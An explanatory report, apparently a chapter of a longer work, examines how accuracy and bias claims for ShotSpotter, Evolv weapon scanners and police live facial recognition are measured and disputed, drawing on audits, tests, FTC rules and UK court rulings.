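ShotSpotter says the 97% comes from what police departments report to it. Officers can complain that an alert was wrong or that a shooting produced no alert, and company staff then decide whether an error occurred. They recognise four kinds of error: an alert without gunfire, gunfire the system detected but did not report, gunfire the sensors missed, and a location more than 25 metres off. If nobody complains about an alert, the company counts it as correct.

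In 2021 ShotSpotter hired Edgeworth Analytics, a consultancy, to check the figure. *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) covers about 672,000 alerts from 2019 to 2021 and gives an accuracy of 97.69%. The analysts worked from ShotSpotter's alert counts, its customers' complaints and its own rulings on those complaints. They checked that these records agreed with each other and redid the arithmetic, which is useful but provides no new evidence about whether anyone fired a gun.

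Edgeworth also reports false positives of 0.36%, the share of alerts that customers reported as wrong. This amounts to a claim that precision is above 99%. New York's records suggest that customers leave many wrong alerts unreported. In June 2023, police there classified 47 of 940 alerts, or 5%, as unfounded, meaning that officers had attributed the noise to something like firecrackers. That figure covers one city in one month, but it is 14 times Edgeworth's.

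The consultants tested for under-reporting by removing the customers who complained least, which lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. In a second test, they assumed that those customers complained as often as the customer at the 5th or 10th percentile, with much the same result. Both tests assume that the other customers report most errors. If a typical police force reports only one false alert in ten, neither test would reveal the under-reporting. For 2019, accuracy fell from 97.39% to 97.03% and then 96.65% as the consultants removed more of the customers who complained least, which is what would happen if under-reporting were inflating the figure.

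A better test would use sounds whose source the testers already know. *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (2021), written by ShotSpotter employees who held shares in the company, reports a live-fire test that the Pittsburgh police carried out. Firing real guns can reveal missed and misplaced shots, but it cannot measure false alerts, because every sound in the test is gunfire. On a web page titled *Has ShotSpotter or any of its customers ever tested the system for false alerts?*, SoundThinking answers with a 0.5% false positive rate, which it credits to Edgeworth, and does not mention a test.

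Duke Law's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* found that 40% of confirmed gunshots in the pilot area in Durham, North Carolina, prompted a 911 call but no ShotSpotter alert. The system alerted police to 26 of 52 serious incidents, while callers reported 50. Some of the missed shots may have been indoors, where the company does not claim to detect gunfire.

### The same alerts, counted by auditors

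The Chicago inspector general examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021, all of which police had responded to. Officers filed a report of a probable gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. Excluding the 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome raises the figure to 10.9%. The higher figure may be fairer, because many of the excluded alerts may have been second alerts for the same incident. Dispatchers had tagged a similar number of events, 8,379, as duplicates.

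The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in June 2024, used a broader test. An alert counted as a confirmed shooting if police found a gun, casings, video, a victim or a witness, made an arrest on the spot, or received a 911 call reporting a shooting. Of the 940 alerts in June 2023, police confirmed 122 and classified 771 as unconfirmed. Police confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts in each of the eight months the auditors sampled.

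Those 940 alerts can produce all of the published figures. In this table, the first row applies the rate from Edgeworth's audit to New York's alerts, and the last row applies the rate from Chicago. The middle rows are New York's own counts.

| Rule for calling an alert correct | Correct, out of 940 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No customer complaint that the company upheld (company) | about 918 | 97.7% |
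| Officers did not classify it as unfounded (police records) | 893 | 95% |
| Officers found evidence or a witness (Comptroller) | 122 | 13% |
| Officers filed a gun-crime report (Chicago inspector general) | about 85 | 9.1% |

The first row is approximate because the company counts missed and misplaced shots as errors, along with false alerts. Precision in New York probably lies between the figures in the middle rows, depending on how many of the 771 unconfirmed alerts were actual gunfire.

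In a letter to the Comptroller, SoundThinking (2024) argued that missing evidence does not prove there was no gunfire. It said that revolvers keep their casings, gunmen pick casings up or fire from cars, wounded people leave, and witnesses refuse to talk. The company attached recordings of what it described as obvious gunfire from alerts that the police had never confirmed. The argument is sound, so 13% can't be read as the system's precision. But the company's own accuracy figure depends on treating a missing complaint as proof of gunfire.

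The letter also relies on a police estimate that 75% to 80% of shootings in New York are not reported to 911. Edgeworth cites a similar figure, 88%, from Washington, DC, research that used ShotSpotter data. If researchers treat every alert without a 911 call as an unreported shooting, false alerts inflate the estimate. Among New York's 122 confirmed shootings, 33 (27%) had no 911 call. The 27% is probably too low, because a 911 call was one way to confirm a shooting.

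New York's contract did not penalise false alerts at all. It required a score of at least 90% on this formula:

score = alerts / (alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed)

In February 2022 Manhattan had 105 alerts, 25 missed shootings and 5 wrongly dismissed ones, for a score of 78%. Another 165 alerts, even if all were for fireworks, would have raised the score to 90%. The auditors said the formula produced artificially high ratings. The Comptroller later declined to register the contract's renewal, citing the incentive to over-report and breaches of procurement rules.

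### Whether the alerts change anything

Police mostly defend ShotSpotter by saying it gets officers to shootings faster. Public data for September 2022 appeared to show a five-minute advantage over 911 calls in New York, but the 911 figure included robberies, burglaries and other emergencies. When the auditors compared alerts only with 911 calls about outdoor gunfire, in June 2023, the advantage was 1 minute 38 seconds. The police replied that people hesitate before calling, but nobody can measure that delay from call records.

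Pittsburgh's city controller, an elected financial watchdog, published a review of ShotSpotter in August 2025. Heisler, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System*, found that police set off about 63% sooner after ShotSpotter alerts than after 911 calls. They also compared the outcomes of alerts and 911 calls, which the Chicago and New York figures do not. Officers classified 25% of ShotSpotter alerts as unfounded, against 24% of 911 calls about gunfire. They wrote reports after 16% of alerts and 14% of calls, and made arrests after fewer than 1% of either. A low rate of confirmed shootings is therefore normal for reports of gunfire, whether they come from ShotSpotter or from 911 callers.

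The controller's headline finding, that 63% of alerts were "productive", means much less because auditors counted "no report needed" as a productive outcome, and that was the most common result. Confirmed gunshot injuries averaged just over 200 a year before the 2018 expansion and 200 a year afterwards. This is weak evidence for or against an effect, because there was no comparison group and sensors covered only a third of the city. SoundThinking's web page *Gunshot Detection Technology* nevertheless lists the review among studies that "confirm ShotSpotter's impact on public safety".

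Better-designed studies have mostly found that ShotSpotter detects more gunfire but does not reduce violence. Northeastern University's *ShotSpotter improves detection and response to gunfire, but doesn't reduce crime* summarises an evaluation in Chicago and Kansas City that found faster detection and arrival but no gains in public safety. The effect on response times is less settled, as researchers in Detroit found no meaningful change, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2026).

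Chicago switched its sensors off in September 2024. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*, published in May 2026, found that emergency response times in the areas that had used them then fell by an average of 4.2 minutes. In *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*, SoundThinking objected that the analysis had no published method and ignored seasonal changes. The project's director, Rob Vargas, told The Daily Line that the analysis did not claim the removal had caused the improvement. The finding deserves the same caution as any other before-and-after figure, including those that vendors publish.

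Chicago may soon buy a replacement for ShotSpotter. *New Survey Finds Support for Gunshot Detection System* (WTTW News, 2026) reports that 69% of residents expected such a system to speed up police responses and 52% expected it to reduce gun crime. The research gives some support to the first belief and little to the second. On November 3, 2026, nearly 72% of voters backed a replacement. City officials had planned to test one firm's system but promised to test several after aldermen objected. On November 18, the council gave the city's procurement chief 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*). A test that compares several vendors could settle the question of false alerts if the city records what caused each sound and does not leave the vendors to count the errors.

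### Evolv's scanners in schools and on the subway

Evolv, a Massachusetts company, sells walk-through weapon scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. People pass through without emptying their bags or pockets. Sensors measure how their belongings disturb an electromagnetic field, and software classifies each disturbance as coming from a weapon or a harmless object. Evolv advertised the scanners as faster and cheaper than metal detectors, and suggested that schools could become weapons-free zones.

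Buyers could cite a favourable 2021 report on Evolv's scanner by a University of Southern Mississippi centre that studies security at sports venues. In 2022 the BBC described a fuller version, which the trade publication IPVM had obtained through a public records request. The scanner had missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs, a result the public version left out. With so few walk-throughs, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 60%. IPVM also reported that Evolv had helped to edit what the centre published. Evolv argued that details of what a scanner misses would help attackers. That is a fair reason to keep some test results from the general public, but not from a school district deciding whether to buy.

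New York City tried the scanners at 20 subway stations for a month in the summer of 2024, although Evolv's chief executive had told investors that subways were not a good use for them. Police scanned 2,749 people. The scanners raised 130 alerts, of which 118 were false, 12 were for knives and none were for guns. The false positive rate was about 4.3%, but so few riders carried weapons that only 9% of the alerts were correct. Nobody searched the 2,619 people who passed without an alert, so any missed weapons went uncounted.

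In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued Evolv, alleging that it had deceptively advertised to schools that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. The FTC cited an October 2022 case in which a student carried a seven-inch knife past a scanner and used it to stab another student. According to the FTC, school officials then chose a more sensitive setting, which produced false alarms about half the time.

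Evolv settled at once. The settlement bars it from making unsupported claims about what its scanners detect, how often they raise false alarms, and how they compare with metal detectors. Evolv also had to let some school customers cancel their contracts. The company stressed that the case concerned past marketing, not whether the scanners were useful. No court ruled on the scanners' performance, but under US law the Commission can act against a claim without proving that the product fails.

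### What the law requires of a seller

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. Under the Commission's substantiation policy, a seller must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A vendor that advertises 97% accuracy and commissions its first proper test afterwards has broken the rule, even if the test supports the figure. If an advertisement refers to a particular kind of proof, such as "independent tests", the seller must have that proof. For other claims, the Commission weighs the type of product and claim, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of substantiating it, and how much evidence experts would expect.

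For health and safety claims, the Commission usually asks for "competent and reliable scientific evidence". This means tests or studies that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods that experts in the field accept as accurate. There must be enough of this evidence to support the claim when considered alongside any contrary results. A randomised trial isn't always required. For a weapon scanner, the evidence would plausibly come from walk-throughs with a realistic mix of weapons and harmless items, at the setting customers use. Customer complaints would be a poor substitute, because most errors don't lead to a complaint.

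The Commission's Endorsement Guides, revised in 2023, explain how it applies the ban on deception to testimonials. An endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinion, and a seller cannot use one to imply a claim that the seller could not support itself. If a police chief in an advertisement credits a product with saving lives, the vendor needs evidence that it does, even if the chief is sincere. The vendor must also disclose any connection, such as payment, that would affect how much weight buyers give the endorsement. PredPol's contractual right to testimonials from Alhambra would be an obvious example of such a connection.

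The same principle covers commissioned research. In one of the guides' examples, a drug company pays an outside organisation to study its product. Even if the researchers control the study, the company should disclose the funding when it advertises the results. SoundThinking's page about false alerts calls Edgeworth an "independent analytics firm" without mentioning that SoundThinking hired it, although Edgeworth's report does disclose this. The guides are not binding, so the Commission would still have to prove that an advertisement was deceptive.

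These rules apply to vendors, even when they repeat a customer's praise, but mostly not to the customer. The Act covers "persons, partnerships, or corporations", and in 1990 a federal appeals court held that a state acting as a government is not a "person" under it. It is less clear whether cities are covered, but a police department that tells residents its scanners work is generally not selling them anything. A claim that a vendor would need evidence to make on its website can therefore be an ordinary political statement when a mayor makes it at a press conference.

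Public agencies answer to auditors, councils, courts and, in some places, laws on surveillance technology. New York's Comptroller advised the police to evaluate ShotSpotter more thoroughly before renewing the contract. The police rejected the advice, arguing that there was not enough time and that a lapse could endanger the public. The Comptroller's auditors replied that almost six months remained.

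## The Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition trials

The Metropolitan Police (the Met) trialled live facial recognition, which checks passers-by against a watchlist, ten times in London between 2016 and 2019. Officers decided whether to stop the people it flagged. Campaigners later calculated from police data that 85% of the Met's alerts had been wrong, while the Met quoted an error rate of 0.017%; both calculations were correct.

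### Trials that were also police operations

The Met used live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 and 2017, at the Remembrance Sunday ceremony in Whitehall in 2017, and at Hull docks to help Humberside Police. It deployed the technology six more times in Stratford, Soho and Romford between June 2018 and February 2019.

During what they called trials, police looked for people they wanted to arrest, and almost everyone who walked past the cameras was an ordinary member of the public. Police stopped people, checked their identity and made arrests. In Romford, an officer photographed someone who seemed to be avoiding the cameras, and police went on to make an arrest. A researcher would have treated that person as declining to take part.

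The London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises the mayor, thought that the Met could have measured the software's errors on volunteers in simulated conditions first. The authorities in Berlin used a watchlist of volunteers. The Met ran one trial of that kind in April 2019, after its other ten, and its evaluators said it was hard to draw lessons from it for real policing. Volunteers can't show how officers behave when an alert may lead to an arrest. But the Met still needed volunteers to count missed faces, so it added a small number of them to the crowds.

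### What Fussey and Murray saw

The most detailed outside account is Fussey and Murray's *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019). Pete Fussey, a sociologist, and Daragh Murray, a human rights lawyer, both at the University of Essex, watched the last six deployments from start to finish. They sat in the control rooms, attended briefings, interviewed officers and read the Met's documents. The Economic and Social Research Council, a public funder, paid for the work. The Met saw a draft to correct factual errors and declined to add a reply. The researchers and the Met's own evaluators used the same counts, so their disagreements are about how to interpret them.

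| Deployment | Watchlist | Alerts | People stopped | Correctly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, June 2018 | 489 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Stratford, July 2018 | 306 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 2,226 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 2,226 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Romford, January 2019 | 2,401 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Romford, February 2019 | 1,996 | 16 | 8 | 3 |

Fussey and Murray set aside four of the 46 alerts, three because the street teams were not yet in place and one because it repeated an earlier match. Officers dismissed 16 of the remaining 42 as not credible and tried to stop the person in the other 26 cases. They lost four people in the crowd and checked the identity of the other 22. The software had matched 14 of those 22 to the wrong person.

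The same 42 alerts can yield several error rates. Of the people stopped, 64% were the wrong person. Of all alerts, 19% were verifiably correct. Evaluators of a similar trial in South Wales counted an alert as false when the operator rejected it, and by that rule the Met's false positive rate was 38%. None of these is the software's precision, because nobody established whether it was right about the 20 people police did not check. If it had been right about all 20, its precision would have been 67%. The true figure must be lower, since two of the dismissed alerts had matched someone of the wrong gender.

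The human check was weaker than the Met's procedures suggest. Commanders told officers at every briefing that a computer match was not enough to confirm an identity. But officers dismissed no alerts until midway through the third deployment the researchers watched, and most of the people they then stopped had been misidentified. In Romford, officers on the street received alerts on handheld devices and often pursued people whom the control room had decided to leave alone. Fussey and Murray called this a "presumption to intervene".

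The Met kept the similarity threshold at the manufacturer's setting of 0.55 throughout. In Soho and at the first Romford deployment, the four people whom police wrongly stopped had similarity scores between 0.55 and 0.59. The five correct matches scored 0.56, 0.61, 0.63, 0.68 and 0.69. With a threshold of 0.60, the police would have stopped none of the four and missed one of the five.

### Two error rates from the same alerts

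After the trials, the Met began to use the technology as a regular policing tool. One deployment, at Oxford Circus in February 2020, shows why the Met and Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, publish such different error rates. According to Big Brother Watch, the cameras scanned 8,600 faces and the software produced eight alerts, seven of them false. The Met divides false alerts by the number of faces scanned, which here gives 0.081%, while Big Brother Watch divides them by the number of alerts, which gives 87.5%.

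The Met's figure is the probability that an ordinary passer-by sets off a false alert. A regulator can use it to work out how many innocent people a deployment will affect. The campaigners' figure is the share of alerts that are false, or 100% minus the precision, which helps an officer judge how much to trust an alert. The two rates differ so much because wanted people are rare in a crowd, as in the invented shopping street.

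South Wales Police recorded 2,825 false matches among 3,140 alerts, or 90%. Big Brother Watch counted 150 false alerts among the Met's 175 between 2016 and May 2023, or about 85%. That figure is a poor guide to later performance, because 102 of the 150 came from the first three deployments, which used a different and apparently less effective algorithm. Excluding those deployments, about two-thirds of the alerts were false.

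Big Brother Watch objects that the Met's rate would still be 0.017% if the software scanned 100,000 people, raised 17 false alerts and found nobody the police wanted. That is correct, and it is a good reason to publish both rates. But the campaigners' rate, like any precision figure, also depends on how many wanted people pass the van. Neither rate counts the wanted people the software missed.

The police have sometimes confused the two rates. In August 2025 the Met said that only 1 in more than 33,000 "potential matches" in 2024 was inaccurate. That figure makes sense only as a rate per face scanned, because a rate that low per alert would require tens of thousands of alerts in a period when the technology led to about 1,000 arrests.

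### The National Physical Laboratory's test

In 2021 the Met won a Home Office grant to test its software, and it hired the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, to do the testing. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports the results. This is a commissioned evaluation, because the police paid for it and supplied the watchlist images, and NEC, which makes the software, wrote the program for one part of the testing. But the NPL followed international standards for biometric tests and published its method and results in detail.

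The NPL recruited 405 volunteers, mostly through agencies that supply film extras, plus some police cadets. They walked past police cameras about 4,000 times during five live deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. To measure how often the software recognised someone on a watchlist, the testers later ran the recorded video against a list that combined the volunteers' photographs with about 178,000 custody images. To measure false matches, they ran the video against the custody images alone, so any match for a volunteer's face was an error.

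The custody images were added because a real watchlist, with at most about 10,000 faces, produces too few errors to study. At a threshold of 0.6, the software wrongly matched volunteers on 0.30% of their passes. Because the chance of a false match rises roughly in proportion to the size of the list, Mansfield divided that rate by 17.8 to get a false positive rate of 0.017%, or 1 in 6,000, for a list of 10,000. The true positive rate was 89%. For earlier versions of the software, Mansfield gives a true positive rate of about 72% and a false positive rate of about 1 in 1,000.

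| Threshold | Volunteers on the list whom the software recognised | Passes with a false match | Asian, Black and White volunteers falsely matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8, 22, 3 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 4, 11, 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 2, 4, 0 |
| 0.60, looser face detection | 89% | 0.30% | 4, 3, 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | 0, 0, 0 |

The headline 89% comes from a run in which the testers let the software accept less clear face images. The Met now sets its threshold at 0.6 or above, typically 0.64 (Jacques, 2025, *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*). At 0.64 the software recognised 79% of volunteers and made no false matches. The Met can therefore claim a very low false positive rate, but should quote the 79% recognition rate with it.

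Even the 79% probably overstates how often the software would recognise wanted people, because the NPL asked volunteers to walk through the cameras' field of view and not to look down at their phones. On the busiest day, the software recognised 91% of the taller volunteers and 77% of the shorter ones, who were more likely to be hidden behind somebody in the crowd.

### "Not statistically significant" and "equal"

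The software was clearly biased at the lower thresholds. At 0.56 it falsely matched about one in five of the Black volunteers, one in twelve of the Asian volunteers and fewer than one in fifty of the White volunteers. Mansfield found this difference statistically significant and recommended a threshold of 0.6 or above where operations allow. At 0.6 the difference was no longer significant, which was enough for the system to count as equitable under the NPL's criteria.

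The police's description of this result has become less careful over time. In 2023, Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* reported that the differences between groups were not statistically significant at some settings. By August 2025 the Met was claiming that its system was free of bias. According to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*, Fussey replied that the NPL's report did not support this claim, because the conclusion rested on "just seven false matches". There were actually twelve false matches, involving seven people, of whom four were Asian, three were Black and none was White.

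The software wrongly matched only seven people in the test, so the lack of a statistically significant difference does not show that the groups face equal risks. If Asian and Black people really faced twice the risk of a false match that White people did, a test with seven wrongly matched people would show a statistically significant gap between White volunteers and the others only about one time in eleven. The police would need a much larger test to support a claim of equal treatment.

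All seven wrongly matched people were Asian or Black, although White volunteers made up 45% of the passes. If everyone had faced the same risk, the chance of this would have been about 1.5%. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence of bias, because the comparison between White volunteers and everyone else was chosen based on the results. Even so, the results don't support the claim that there is no bias.

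The difference in missed matches was also close to the cut-off for statistical significance. At a threshold of 0.6, the software recognised Black women on 83% of their passes and everyone else on 90%. The NPL calculated that a gap this large would arise by chance 5.1% of the time, just above its 5% cut-off. A slightly larger test with the same recognition rates would have found a significant difference.

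Fussey's argument is weaker at 0.64, the threshold the Met uses. He complained that the NPL had not assessed false matches at that setting, but it had, and it found none. The test therefore showed that false matches are rare at 0.64, but not whether they fall evenly across demographic groups.

### A year of live use

The Met's records of live use also show few false alerts. In the year to September 2025, its cameras scanned more than three million faces and led to 962 arrests. According to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, the software falsely flagged ten people, eight of whom were Black. Officers did not stop four of the ten and spoke to the others for less than five minutes each. For the calendar year 2025, the Met reported 12 false alerts, and South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports 3.5 million faces scanned and 1,010 arrests.

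By the campaigners' measure, this is a great improvement. Big Brother Watch (2025) pointed out that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. If so, 962 arrests imply at least 1,900 alerts, and the ten false alerts would be about 0.5% of the total, compared with 85% before. Better software and a higher threshold probably explain much of the change. Some of it may come from how police record alerts. Big Brother Watch's observers had earlier seen officers log matches as true without stopping the person to check.

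The Met said that the ethnic imbalance was not statistically significant and that the sample was very small. But if false alerts were equally likely for everyone scanned, about half of those scanned would have to be Black for there to be more than a 5% chance that eight or more of ten false alerts involved Black people. Black people make up a far smaller share of London's population. The Met's statement could be true if the cameras were in places where about half the crowd was Black, or if the force compared the ten people with another group, such as the people on its watchlists.

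The software may not be the only cause. Fussey and Murray cite US government tests in which facial recognition was more likely to confuse two people from the same ethnic group. If Black people are over-represented on the watchlist, a Black passer-by will be compared with more similar faces. Location also matters, and the Met attributes imbalances in its alerts to where it sends the cameras. A regulator needs to separate these causes because they have different remedies.

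### What the arrests prove

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) presents the 962 arrests as its main evidence that the technology works. The arrests do show that officers found people they were looking for. One man arrested at the 2025 carnival had been wanted since October 2015, so it is reasonable to think ordinary policing would not have found him that day.

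The number of arrests does not measure the software's accuracy, because it can include mistaken matches and leave out correct ones. In Soho in 2018, officers stopped someone the software had mistaken for another person, found that the person they had stopped was wanted for a different offence, and made an arrest. In Romford, the software correctly recognised someone who was still on an out-of-date watchlist although the courts had already dealt with their case, and officers took no action.

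Arrest counts also do not show the effect of the cameras, because that depends on what the officers would otherwise have done with the same hours. Some of the 962 people would have been caught anyway, and officers working through a list of addresses would make arrests too. The Met could estimate the difference by randomly choosing which weeks or places get the cameras and comparing arrests of wanted people per officer hour with and without them.

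A fixed-camera pilot in Croydon, from October 2025 to March 2026, shows why this is needed. According to UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders*, the Met credited the pilot with 173 arrests and said that crime in the area had fallen 10.5% from a year earlier. The force had chosen Croydon partly for its high crime rate, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*, so this before-and-after figure has the same weakness as PredPol's.

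The cameras in Croydon scanned about 470,000 faces. In another London trial, the British Transport Police, who cover the railways, scanned more than 500,000 and spent £320,000. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that the rail trial produced one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition. Results depend heavily on where the cameras are and who is on the watchlist, so the arrest rate in Croydon is a poor guide to the rate elsewhere.

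Karen Yeung, a law professor at the University of Birmingham, and her co-author Li compared police trials held in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice between 2016 and 2020. Their 2025 study, summarised in the University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a 'Wild West'*, found that the trials had produced no clear evidence of operational benefits. Yeung and Li argue that "trial" was a misleading name for the Met's deployments, because the people arrested faced real legal consequences and nobody tried to assess the harms. They also point out that a correct match does not by itself lead to a lawful arrest. Trained officers still have to find the person, and an alert alone does not give them the reasonable suspicion that British police need to detain someone. The study stops in 2020, so it does not show how accurate the present software is, but the Met's recent reports still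 lack the comparison needed to show a benefit.

### The High Court's ruling in 2026

On 23 February 2024, police near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, after the software matched him to an image of his brother. The NPL's test had included one pair of identical twins, and the software never confused them. The officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the watchlist, but they still questioned him and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give his fingerprints. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, took the Met to court. The Met rewrote its policy while the case was pending and paid Thompson a settlement over the original claim. He and Carlo then challenged the new policy.

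In April 2026, Holgate and Farbey (2026) rejected the challenge in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, holding that the force's September 2024 policy limited officers' discretion clearly enough to satisfy human rights law. The policy sets out who may go on a watchlist and where cameras may go, limits the Court of Appeal had found lacking in South Wales in the Bridges case. Fussey and Murray had thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the original trials unlawful. The 2026 ruling does not settle whether the trials were lawful, because it concerned only the 2024 policy.

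The High Court did not rule on whether live facial recognition works, but the Met's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, welcomed its judgment with the words "Live Facial Recognition works" in the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. The judges wrote that the case was not concerned with the merits of the technology, and they refused to admit an expert's reports on its reach and effectiveness because these did not bear on the legal question. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or breached the police's equality duty, and the judges were not persuaded by the concerns about discrimination on the evidence before them. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, notes that the narrow framing of the challenge left significant questions unanswered.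 Thompson has said he will appeal, but an appeal on the same grounds would not test whether the technology is accurate, fair or effective either.

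## Essex Police and the duty to check a supplier's claims

In 2020 Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, won a case against South Wales Police. The Court of Appeal held that the force should have found out whether its software was biased, although nobody had shown that it was. Thompson and Carlo did not ask the High Court whether the Met had properly checked its own software for bias. In 2024 Essex Police began regular deployments with a different supplier's software. One outside test found that this software recognised 89% of the people it should have, and another found 51%.

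### What the Bridges ruling requires

Bridges challenged two deployments, one in a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and one at an arena in March 2018. Part of his case relied on the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010, which requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. He argued that the force had never tried to find out whether the software discriminated, though he did not allege that it did.

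The lower court dismissed this complaint because it saw no firm evidence of bias and because an officer reviewed every match before anyone acted on it. In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal said this "put the cart before the horse". An authority that has never looked for bias will have no evidence of it. The duty requires an authority to take reasonable steps to learn how a policy might affect people of different races and sexes, including acquiring information it lacks. The authority must do this before it adopts the policy and continue afterwards, and it cannot delegate the job. The judges did not accept the officer's review as a substitute, since people also make mistakes when they identify strangers.

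NEC, which made the software, would not disclose how it had trained it, citing commercial confidentiality. The Court of Appeal thought NEC's position might be understandable, but held that it did not release South Wales Police from its own duty. The force had never satisfied itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias. After Bridges, a force whose supplier will not disclose such details has to test the software without them, buy from another supplier or not use the technology.

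The duty concerns process, so a force that investigates properly and finds some bias may still decide how much weight to give it. The judges in Bridges required only reasonable steps, and they set no sample size or maximum error rate. In a passage quoted by the Law Gazette, they hoped forces would make sure that "everything reasonable which could be done had been done". Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, see Bridges as part of a trend, along with decisions in Canada and the Netherlands, in which courts expect governments to test their algorithms instead of leaving the testing to the public.

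### What Essex had before it deployed

Essex Police ran a pilot in 2023 and chose a supplier in the first half of 2024. Digital Barriers provides the system, and the Israeli company Corsight provides the algorithm that compares faces. No national rule required a particular test, so the force asked the supplier for any independent tests of bias. In *Equality impact assessment* (2026), Stephen Jennings, the detective superintendent who authorises the deployments, lists the results the force received, which come from two US government tests, both from 2022.

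The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measured how often an algorithm called Corsight_003 wrongly matched two different people. At a threshold that gave White men a false match rate of 0.10%, the rate was 0.07% for Black men, 0.05% for White women and 0.11% for Black women. The supplier subtracted the lowest rate from the highest, called the result a "bias differential" of 0.0006, and said that no other algorithm had a lower one.

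The gap looks tiny when one rate is subtracted from another because all four rates are tiny, but Black women's false match rate was 2.2 times White women's. These rates are for comparing one face with one other face, whereas a street camera compares each face with a whole watchlist. With 2,000 faces on the list, they would produce one to two false matches for every passer-by. No force could work at the threshold used to produce these rates, so they are weak evidence about fairness at the much stricter threshold Essex uses.

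Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment*, published in May 2025, reported that NIST's public data did not contain the 0.0006 figure. NIST does publish the ratio between the highest and lowest false match rates across groups defined by age as well as sex and ethnicity. Corsight's ratio was 113, and at least 21 algorithms did better, the best with a ratio of 5. Corsight called the article "partial, manipulated and misleading" but did not identify any error in it.

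In the other US test, the Department of Homeland Security found that Corsight's software recognised people 99.8% of the time, and at least 99.3% of the time for every skin tone. Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch pointed out that this test looked for bias in correct matches and not in the false matches that lead police to stop the wrong person. Corsight advertised itself as "#1" based on the test, but the department said it did not know what the claim referred to.

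The force ran its own test on 23 and 24 July 2024, with police officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities. Jennings reports no false alerts at a threshold of 45, on a scale of 1 to 100, and says the force then chose 55 to be safer. He does not give the number of officers or passes. If the officers had walked past 300 times in total, zero false alerts would be consistent with a true rate as high as 1 in 100. On a busy day in Southend, that rate would produce several hundred false alerts.

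Deployments began in August 2024. An earlier version of the impact assessment, which Big Brother Watch obtained under freedom of information law, said the force would set the threshold at 0.6 or above because false alerts were equitable at that level. The figure came from the NPL's 2023 test of the NEC software used by the Met. Different algorithms do not share a similarity-score scale, so a test of NEC's software at 0.6 does not show how Corsight's performs at 0.6. Essex was using 0.55 in any case. Karen Yeung, the law professor who compared the earlier police trials, called the assessment "clearly inadequate" and the product of cutting and pasting.

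In answer to another information request, the force said that by 16 January 2025 it had neither done nor commissioned any "formal or detailed" testing. It told Computer Weekly that its contract required the supplier to make sure there had been enough testing. That clause is sensible, but under Bridges the duty stays with the force regardless of the contract. The force had asked for test results before buying and was planning a proper test with the University of Cambridge, but by the time that test took place it had already deployed the system more than 30 times.

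### Four false alerts in 2.6 million faces

Essex had little formal testing to show, but its operational record was very good. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025) reported one false alert in 383,356 scans. By February 2026, according to Jennings, the force had carried out 76 deployments, scanned 2,586,230 faces and made 120 arrests. The software had raised 350 positive alerts and 4 false ones, which is about one false alert per 650,000 faces and a precision of about 99%.

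Essex Police report the same four false alerts on their website, but give the number of faces as "more than 108,000", which would make the rate 1 in 27,000. They also blame all four on poor-quality images. Jennings's account supports this for two of them, a thumbnail in October 2024 and a 1.9-kilobyte file in August 2025. He describes another image as reasonable, and its match scored 55.19, barely over the threshold. The last was a large side-on photograph of a missing child, and the match scored 75.46. A threshold high enough to prevent that match would have made the software miss many of the people the force was looking for.

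Nobody knows how many wanted people walked past unflagged, so these records, however good, don't measure misses. The software could have the same false alert rate, and precision close to 99%, whether it caught 90% of wanted passers-by or only 10%.

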